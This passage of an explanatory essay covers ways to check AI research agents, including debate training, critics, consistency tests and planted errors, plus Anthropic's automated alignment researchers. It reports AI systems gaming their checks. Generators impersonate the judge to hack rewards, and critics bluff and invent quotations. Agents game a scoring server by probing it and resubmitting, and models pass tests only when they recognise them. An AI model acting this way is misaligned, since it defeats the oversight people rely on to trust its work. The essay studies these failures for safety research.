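Carro and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference between people and models. Most of the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debaters had little to teach them, whereas the facts were new to the people. If so, the human gains resemble the gains from hidden stories, because the debate again supplied information that the judge lacked. That is useful, but it is little evidence of how debate would help a judge who has all the facts and draws the wrong conclusion from them.

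The researchers tried to create mistaken AI judges by instructing models to hold a false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge both to stay in character and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. Rahman and colleagues had better results with a similar method. They gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants, and these judges reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a role.

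Having panels of AI judges vote did not significantly improve accuracy, and when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, even when they were right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personal backgrounds.

The judge's ability seems to matter in other subjects too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats consultancy only when the weaker judge is above a certain level of capability.

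### When the debaters are far more capable than the judge

Debate is supposed to be useful for supervising systems much more capable than their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the chance of success changes as that gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent, and rated the players with the Elo system that chess uses. If G is the overseer's rating and H is the opponent's, then

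chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. These ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues compared them with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models answered better.

Models with higher general ratings were better at judging debates but no better at winning them. This is encouraging because it suggests that more persuasive debaters will not necessarily mislead a competent judge. The gap in ability between debater and judge still matters if the judge is weak. The researchers fitted lines to the ratings and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the AI's general rating was 400 points above the overseer's.

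| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Success generally falls as the gap widens. Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the judge contributes almost nothing. In the other games, an overseer who acts at random almost never wins.

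These estimates go well beyond the data. The most capable model tested was only 274 points above the least capable, and the debates used just 20 questions from each of four collections. The estimates also assume that overseers can work in stages, with each model checking a slightly stronger one, and that they use the best number of stages. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. But neither this experiment nor the one by Carro and colleagues gives much reason to expect that a weak judge can rely on debate alone.

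### Using the verdict as a reward

In all the experiments so far, the debaters did not learn from the judge's decisions. This protected the judge, because debaters trained on its decisions keep whatever habits win, even misleading ones. Training models on human approval made them better at misleading people, and the same could happen with an AI judge.

Early work on training debaters still used stories hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) showed for the first time that training a model to debate against itself made its judge more accurate. But the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether a model learns from this training to give better answers.

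Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge takes the place of human raters. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task. The training repeats four steps:

1. A generator, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class of models, receives a competition-style mathematics problem. It reasons in private and then writes out a solution.
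2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short objection.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It judges each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the shared model to earn more in both roles. The judge is frozen, which means that it never changes.

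The researchers used the true answers only to track this process. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model without a critic. Its accuracy rose for a while and then fell, although its rewards from the judge kept rising. The generator had learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

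With a critic, the generator did not start using impersonation, and its accuracy stayed close to its peak for the rest of training. The researchers also trained a model on the true answers to show what a perfect judge might achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

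The critic raised the peak by 2.1 points, closing 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the version with a critic has the higher peak, but note that this figure overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. On a question with no answer key, a company could not see when accuracy had started to fall, so it would not know when to stop training. A method that stays near its best level does not need to be stopped at the right moment. It is slower, though, because only half of each batch trains the generator's solutions and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

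To detect reward hacking, the researchers followed the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The measure they used, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It registers both kinds of mistake:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of right answers rejected. For the imaginary judge who accepted 720 of 800 right answers and 60 of 200 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.58. It falls to 0.12 after the training that raised the number of wrong answers accepted to 160. In the DeepMind experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

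Simpler remedies did not work. When the researchers showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the generator learned to exploit this even faster. Dividing solutions into short numbered steps lowered the peak and led to a steeper decline. Critics that did not train alongside the generator were no better than having no critic. This last result conflicts with another group's finding that improving the critic as well as the generator added little. That group selected the best of many attempts instead of training the model.

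### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic is also rewarded for convincing the judge, so it can learn to mislead the judge. The first DeepMind trials did not limit how much the critic could write. Its objections grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The researchers restored the balance by setting limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward for going over. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training will probably produce judge hacking by default.

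A 150-word limit can be too short to explain a subtle error. The limit also did not make the critics honest. One version of their instructions told them to confirm correct solutions, which they did often early in training but rarely by the end. They found real gaps in the reasoning, but they also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems. Critics with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

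The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it did so at first but later returned to solving the problems, because right answers earned more reward. This was a mild test, since a model that had acquired a harmful aim in training might be much harder to correct.

Critics behaved worse when the judge was weaker. The researchers handicapped the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic then relied on bluffing, inventing quotations and accusing the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge. The generator also behaved badly in its replies, writing words in capitals and making accusations against the critic. With the normal judge, replies did not help.

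Another team used a similar design at about the same time and saw critics exploit the judge throughout training. Its generator also became more accurate at mathematics, but the judge rejected more and more correct answers because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the game, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer answer.

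Several differences might explain why the DeepMind judge held up better. Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and the team had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. A critic that sees mostly right answers has few real errors to find, so false accusations may be its best way to win. The other team also used a small model as its main judge and let its critics write well over 150 words. DeepMind's own trials support these last two explanations, since its critics misbehaved when they had no word limit and when they faced a handicapped judge. Having the last word cannot fully explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the two designs, so their relative importance is unknown.

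### From mathematics to questions without answers

A mathematics problem has a fixed answer, and judges who doubt a solution can try to solve the problem themselves. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible or flattering arguments when a question has no fixed answer. They call the transfer to other kinds of question the most critical issue their work leaves open.

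Mathematics may have made the judge's task harder than necessary, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. Finding an error therefore did not settle the verdict, and the judge might have to solve the problem independently. If the question were only whether an argument contains a serious mistake, a critic could settle it by pointing to one. That approach might suit some questions about research, such as whether a program ran every experiment its author reported.

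Other results suggest that the judge would be a greater obstacle outside mathematics. In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to train critics. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but those that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. So a critic may be able to recognise the correct verdict and still fail to convince the judge, even on a question with a definite answer.

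Tricks that work on a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from true answers lost much of its advantage on new problems, while the reward earned from the judge carried over better. Their explanation is that a weakness in the judge can be exploited on almost any question, whereas mathematical methods apply to particular problems. If so, a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

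The answer key also helped the researchers check that their method was working. A company without one could still notice a critic that wins almost every debate, and it could limit the length of objections until the two sides were evenly matched. But evenly matched sides do not guarantee accurate verdicts. If the company trained its research agent this way on questions such as whether its next model is honest, a critic might learn to look for revealing file names, provided the judge understood why they mattered. It might equally learn to complain that fifty experiments are too few, if that objection won more often, and the company would have no accuracy curve to show which had happened.

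## Testing predictions, consistency and track record

Review, critics and debate all end with a judge deciding what to believe. A company can also test an answer by working out what else should be true if the answer is correct, then checking whether those things are true. This doesn't require asking anyone whether the answer looks right.

### Predictions

To test a conclusion by prediction, someone works out an observable event that should follow from it, writes the prediction down and then checks whether the event happens. For example, the agent that ran the fifty honesty experiments concluded that the new model is honest. If so, the model should still tell the truth after someone renames the file whose name reveals the test. This prediction tests the conclusion better than a fifty-first experiment of the same design would, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test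 would pass that experiment too.

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should count:

odds of honesty afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if the model is honest ÷ chance of the result if it behaves well only in tests)

Suppose the company thinks honesty is four times as likely as the alternative. Either kind of model would almost certainly pass the fifty-first experiment, so a pass leaves the odds at about 4 to 1, however often the agent repeats it. If an honest model has a 99% chance of passing under the new file name and the other kind has a 33% chance, a pass triples the odds to 12 to 1.

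The 33% is a guess, though. The model might recognise the test from some other clue, and a pass would then be much weaker evidence. Somebody also has to judge what each explanation predicts. That is easier than judging whether the model is honest, but they can still get it wrong. A failed prediction can also mislead, for instance if renaming the file broke the script.

The simplest prediction is that repeating an experiment will give the same result. Repeating it with new random settings shows how much of the result was luck. *TasteVal* (2026) had AI models predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, and reran 24 of the experiments nine times each. From the spread in the repeated scores, it estimated that even a perfect forecaster would miss by at least 0.211 on average, on the study's scale. Guessing that each experiment would match the best score so far gave an average error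 of 0.561, so more than a third of that error was noise.

Replication can reveal that a result was due to luck, but it repeats any flaw in the experiment's design. If the agent reran its fifty experiments with the same script, the model would be given the same file name. A second team working from a written description would probably choose a different name, unless the team was made up of copies of the same AI.

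### Answers that arrive later

Some predictions take months to resolve. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) recommends that researchers timestamp the model, its instructions and its forecasts before they collect the papers that will show whether the forecasts were right. This prevents anyone from adjusting a forecast to fit the outcome.

Predictions can be tested faster on completed research if the results appeared after the model's training data ends. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions about the outcomes of physics, chemistry and biology experiments, drawn from papers that appeared after March 2025. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the experiments they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The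 models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, so their ratings did not help identify which predictions to trust. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

Even with a cutoff date, a model may have seen the results, perhaps through a search tool or an early announcement. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) therefore also tests forecasts of benchmark scores from new papers, made immediately after release, before outside search engines had indexed the papers. On 79 such results, GPT-5 with a search tool missed by 14.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for always guessing the average score. At least some of its forecasting ability was therefore probably real.

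The same approach can test general theories. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) had an AI system propose scientific laws using knowledge up to June 2025, then compared 2,983 of them with 4,554 papers from the following six months. This works only for laws that somebody tested in that time. It can also favour cautious theories, since a law that predicts what everyone expects is usually right.

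An agent can also make predictions about experiments it proposes. In *rTaste* (2026), six models proposed small experiments, set a threshold for success and forecast whether each result would pass it. A separate agent then tried to run all the experiments. The proposing models had done their own reading and searching, but their forecasts were not measurably better than those of the same models given only the original paper and the written proposals. Each condition ran only once, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit.

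Waiting to see whether a prediction comes true is a useful test only if the outcome eventually becomes known. For example, if a company's new model lies only when nobody can catch it, the prediction that nobody will catch it lying will come true even though the model is dishonest.

### Answers that have to agree

Software engineers often have to test programs without knowing the correct output. A test oracle is any means of determining whether an output is correct. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), the oracle problem is that the correct output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain.

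In 1998, T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, a way to find errors without knowing the correct answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. For example, someone testing a calculator may not know the sine of 37 degrees, but knows that it equals the sine of 143 degrees. If the calculator gives two different numbers, at least one is wrong. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a single rule like this can check millions of automatically generated cases.

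Renaming scheming_test.py is also a metamorphic test, because an honest model should tell the truth whatever the file is called. A tester who systematically changes details that should not matter, such as names, dates and the order of files, could find this fault without suspecting the file name. Critics, by contrast, often miss a fault unless somebody has told them what to look for.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to AI systems whose individual answers people cannot check. They wrote a consistency rule as

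P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here P is a relation between the inputs, f is the model, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy whenever P holds. One violation proves that the model is wrong about at least one input, but does not show which.

Fluri and colleagues' clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates a position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, turning the board around should not change the rating. They tested this on 200,000 positions. The rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Even a beginner who can't tell who is winning can see that these ratings contradict each other.

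Giving the program eight times as much search reduced its failures by only a factor of three to seven. Deliberately looking for bad cases revealed up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on random inputs therefore gives little assurance if someone, or the system itself, might look for the exceptions.

The rule behind a consistency test also has to be right. Rotating a chessboard gives an equivalent position, but replacing a word with a synonym can change the meaning of a sentence. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that only about 60% of 937 apparent violations examined by hand were real faults. A person has to separate the real faults from the false alarms, so the check again depends on judgment.

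### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

Forecasts are easy to check for consistency because probabilities must follow exact rules. Suppose an AI gives a 30% chance that a company will release its next model this year, and a 40% chance that the company will release it this year and somebody will find a serious fault in it before the year ends. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because the second forecast also requires the release, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong whatever the company does.

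Betting measures how serious the error is. If each forecast is treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens, somebody could buy a ticket on A for 30 cents, sell one on both A and B happening for 40 cents, and keep the 10-cent difference whatever happens.

| Outcome | Ticket on A pays | Owed on the ticket for A and B | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
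| A happens without B | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| A does not happen | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts obeys the rules of probability if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested whether 15 models gave consistent probabilities for stock returns, asking each question in a separate session. One model gave a 40.00% chance that a return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the next range, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined, although the first two add up to 78.33%. A bettor could exploit such inconsistencies for a guaranteed profit, which averaged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the inconsistency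 tenfold.

An earlier study, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), found that most models did very well on two simpler measures of consistency. The separate sessions may explain part of the difference, because a model could not see its earlier answers. Andrews and Sarkar also used a stricter measure, which accounts for every logical relation among the questions.

More consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. But Andrews and Sarkar note that "coherence is not accuracy". For example, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent but almost certainly wrong.

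Correcting an inconsistency does not always improve the forecast that matters. In the example, moving both forecasts to 35% reduces their combined squared error whatever happens, but if A does not happen, the forecast for A was better at 30%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting inconsistent forecasts from GPT-5.1. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. The last column of the table is based on how far probabilities that should add up to 100% were from that total.

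| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasons behind them | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move to the nearest consistent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasons from their method, its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Their results suggest that an inconsistency is most useful as a sign that the reasoning should be rechecked.

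According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), other researchers found that training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent, although they had not aimed for this. Rewarding consistency may not improve accuracy as well, because a model can earn the reward by making its errors agree, and the fifty honesty experiments already agree with one another perfectly.

### Extrapolating from a track record

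A company might trust an agent's conclusion because the agent has usually been right before. The company would test the agent on questions with known answers and assume that it does about as well on questions without known answers. This tests the agent itself, whereas sandwiching tests methods of oversight on questions that experts can answer.

Joshua Clymer sets out the hopeful case in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*. He is replying to the worry that people who cannot do the research themselves will train AI systems to repeat their own mistakes. His plan is to reward good research habits instead of agreement with the grader, in four steps:

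1. Developers give agents questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy will affect university enrolment.
2. The graders score how well the agents respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties.
3. Developers test the agents on later work. They might withhold everything written after 2020, for instance, and see how many of the main discoveries since then the agents can make.
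4. If the agents do well, developers ask several of them, trained in slightly different ways, to research a question such as whether to release a model.

Clymer compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already moving in roughly the right direction. The graders only need to recognise when an agent is improving its beliefs, so they can start without knowing the right answers. He asks only that the agents reach better conclusions than people would without them.

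His argument depends on the agents mostly trying to do their job, even as the work gets harder. He suggests that agents could monitor one another and correct any that start to drift. He accepts that the plan fails if an agent's real aim is to win approval, because it would seek the truth only while graders could tell the difference. He also thinks AI systems may well flatter people by default.

One reader replied that an agent may be able to tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate. It could then be careful when people can evaluate its work and careless, or worse, when it does original research. Its track record would be excellent but would give no evidence of this difference. Clymer answers a related objection, about subtly bad work, by saying that agents trained to look for subtle mistakes will also look for them in their own work. This is plausible if the agent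 has good intentions, but the company is partly trying to find out whether it does.

More generally, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, from an easier task used for training, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. An agent could become excellent at the easier task without becoming good at the true one, especially if the existing tests measure honesty badly. They point out that nobody can directly measure whether the skill carries over without a way to check the agent's work on the true task. They see two ways forward: a theory of how AI systems generalise that is good enough to predict whether the skill will carry over, or better ways to check the true task.

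Experiments can at least test the extrapolation when people know both sets of answers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that learned from past research to predict which of two ideas would work better. It outperformed human experts and made useful predictions about unpublished ideas, which supports Clymer's view. But the researchers could not rule out that it relied on superficial features of the ideas.

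In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke reliance on superficial features. They tested two approaches to getting true answers from a model without reliable labels. One trains on easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and applies the result to harder ones. The other uses no labels and looks for a pattern in the model's answers or internal activity that treats a statement and its opposite consistently.

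Both approaches had done well on standard tests. Canavan and colleagues then made the questions more like those a company would face. In some mathematics problems, they added a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Many methods followed the character's opinion, because that pattern was as consistent as the truth and stood out more. In another test, they mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would assign lower confidence to the opinions. No method did reliably well on any challenge, and combining the two approaches helped only partly.

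These experiments show that a good track record can depend on features of the test questions that nobody noticed. The models were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so a research agent might not make the same mistake.

### Planting known errors

A track record can also belong to the check itself, if someone plants errors in a body of work and counts how many the check finds. If it finds the same share of the real errors, a simple formula estimates how many there are:

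real errors in total ≈ real errors found × (errors planted ÷ planted errors found)

Suppose a reviewer plants 50 errors in the agent's code and reports, and the check finds 40 of them along with 20 real ones. If the check finds real errors at the same 80% rate, there are about 25 in total, so about five remain. But if it finds only half of the real errors, there are 40 in total and it has missed 20. The reviewer would see the same results in both cases.

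For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Paul Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. For example, he removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the possibility that some were unreported.

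Litvak's first set of errors was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them, so he had to make harder ones. The share found therefore depends on who plants the errors as well as on the check. He does not know how his errors compare with those in real papers. If omissions are common in real work, a score of 71 out of 100 overstates how well the check works.

A check that flags everything would catch every planted error, so the test also needs error-free work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers one clean copy of each paper and three with planted errors, from subtle to blatant. It spread the errors over three copies because so many mistakes in one paper would be unrealistic.

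*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compares planted bugs with real ones in computer chip designs. Twelve models reviewed 42 designs, each in one version with a real bug and one with a planted bug. Most of the real bugs came from failed attempts by AI systems to write the design. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), so a test using only planted bugs would have predicted about a third of the misses that occurred with real bugs.

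A likely reason is that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol in otherwise correct code, while a real bug is in code that an AI wrote to look right. Training on human approval should widen this gap because it removes the mistakes that judges notice.

The difficulty with real errors is being sure that they are errors. In Mahmud's original set of 120 designs, six of the supposed bugs turned out to be quirks of the simulator, and these six made up half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed.

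Researchers can also plant faults in a model. The company could train a copy of its model to lie about one subject, then ask the agent to assess the copy. If the agent declared it honest after fifty experiments, the company would know not to rely on the agent's method. Catching the lies would show only that the agent can catch lies like the planted ones.

*AuditBench* (2026) offers a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods. The models are trained not to confess, because models that confess freely are too easy to catch to represent real deception. *How to train your model organism* (2026) supports this concern. It planted biases in models and had an AI auditor look for them. When the auditor could only question a model from outside, it succeeded more often with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Most models that are made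 faulty on purpose may therefore be poor stand-ins for a model that hides its fault well.

### Anthropic's first automated researchers

Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers combined several of these checks. In the first, from April 2026, nine agents scored 0.97 at training a strong model from a weak model's labels, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had reached 0.23. The agents submitted predictions to a remote server, which returned a score without revealing the correct answers.

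The agents still found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained the same model with many random settings and kept whichever version happened to score best. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answers from whether the score returned by the server rose or fell.

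Wen and colleagues had tried to make the task hard to cheat, but they had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks. But since every trick they found surprised them, there may have been others.

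The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect using the test questions to choose their methods, and the winning score was probably somewhat too high. For a fairer test, the researchers took two of the best methods from the original task, judging which of two chat replies people would prefer, and tried them on other subjects, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming.

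The prediction that a method would also help a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not come true, since the small gain could have been noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' "most effective", but in the full report it is one that scored 0.78 on the original task. The result therefore suggests that such methods may transfer poorly, but it does not test the method that scored 0.97.

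### Hidden benchmarks, audits and larger models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's follow-up in August 2026 made cheating harder. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. For each of the ten kinds of bad behaviour, the agents could improve their score on three to five benchmarks, while the operating system blocked their access to another. Before each training run, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which the researchers froze so that the agent could not change its explanation after seeing the result.

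On the visible benchmarks, the best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The gains carried over to the hidden benchmark. In a separate experiment, agents that worked on only one visible benchmark did not find a method that carried over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

Chen and colleagues then applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted. They also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every behaviour and conversation length. The audits are probably the study's strongest evidence, because the researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit but did not use Petri to choose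 anything.

A monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

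The agents also beat the proposals of 28 human safety researchers, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

The study also included a trial on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. But Petri was no longer an independent check in this trial, because the agent was trying to raise its Petri score. Some of the 65% may reflect better performance on Petri in particular.

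*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the study with a more cautious title, warns that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Agents cannot work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

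## Combining checks that can fail together

Chen and colleagues combined several checks so that one might catch a problem another missed. Together, imperfect checks can provide very strong evidence, but only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

### Ten studies and one shared assumption

Suppose a company runs ten studies of its next model, each with a 90% chance of passing if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, one pass triples the odds that the model is safe. Suppose also that the studies are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the model was safe could not use one study's result to predict another's. Ten passes would then multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so starting odds of 4 to 1 in favour of safety would become about 236,000 to 1.

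Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model cannot recognise a test, and that there is a 10% chance this is false. If it is false, an unsafe model passes each study as often as a safe one does. Then

chance of ten passes if the model is safe = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

chance of ten passes if it is unsafe = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

The ratio is about 10 to 1. The same company would end with odds of 40 to 1 that the model is safe, which leaves a 1 in 41 chance that it is unsafe.

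| Studies, all passing | Odds multiply by, if independent | Odds multiply by, with a 10% chance of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 10.0 |

The last column never passes 10, however many studies the company adds, because an unsafe model always has that 10% chance of looking exactly like a safe one. Lowering the chance of a false assumption from 10% to 1% would raise the figure for ten studies to about 100. A day spent looking for ways the model could recognise a test might therefore be more useful than ninety further studies.

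The 10% is invented, and a real company would have to estimate it by judgment. The ten passes don't help with that estimate, because the company would see them even if the assumption were false.

### How correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues think that automated safety research could go wrong in this way on a large scale. They consider a plan in which a company's AI agents help assess the safety of its next model. If the assessment shows low risk, the company deploys that model, which then helps assess its own successor. They worry that an assessment could be confident but unintentionally wrong. They set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents, and the case where nobody finds a way to make the next model safe and everyone knows it.

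A body of research can leave people overconfident because individual studies contain mistakes that reviewers miss. It can also do so when every study is right about its own uncertainty but somebody combines them badly. In one example, an agent writes ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

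People's research has both problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect worse from AI:

- Training on human approval leaves mostly the mistakes that reviewers miss, and agents trained on the same reward also pick up the same biases from it.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. The revealing file name is one case. A less obvious one is that models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the wording of a test might give it away.
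- Copies of one model share weights, training data and training methods, so they are more likely than separate human teams to make the same mistake.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can, and reviewers may feel pressure to hurry. There are also more connections to check. Ten papers form 45 pairs and 968 larger groups, any of which could share a weakness.
- A solution for very advanced AI might depend on concepts that people do not have, or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. Nobody could then find the errors in it.

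Checking papers in pairs would not be enough, because their errors can be related in ways that appear only when three or more are examined together. Two tosses of a fair coin show how this can happen. The first result, the second result and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, but any two also determine the third. The connections between errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not do so becomes unreliable at once.

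Agents may eventually invent measures of safety as well as try to improve them. A flaw in one measure would then affect every study that used it.

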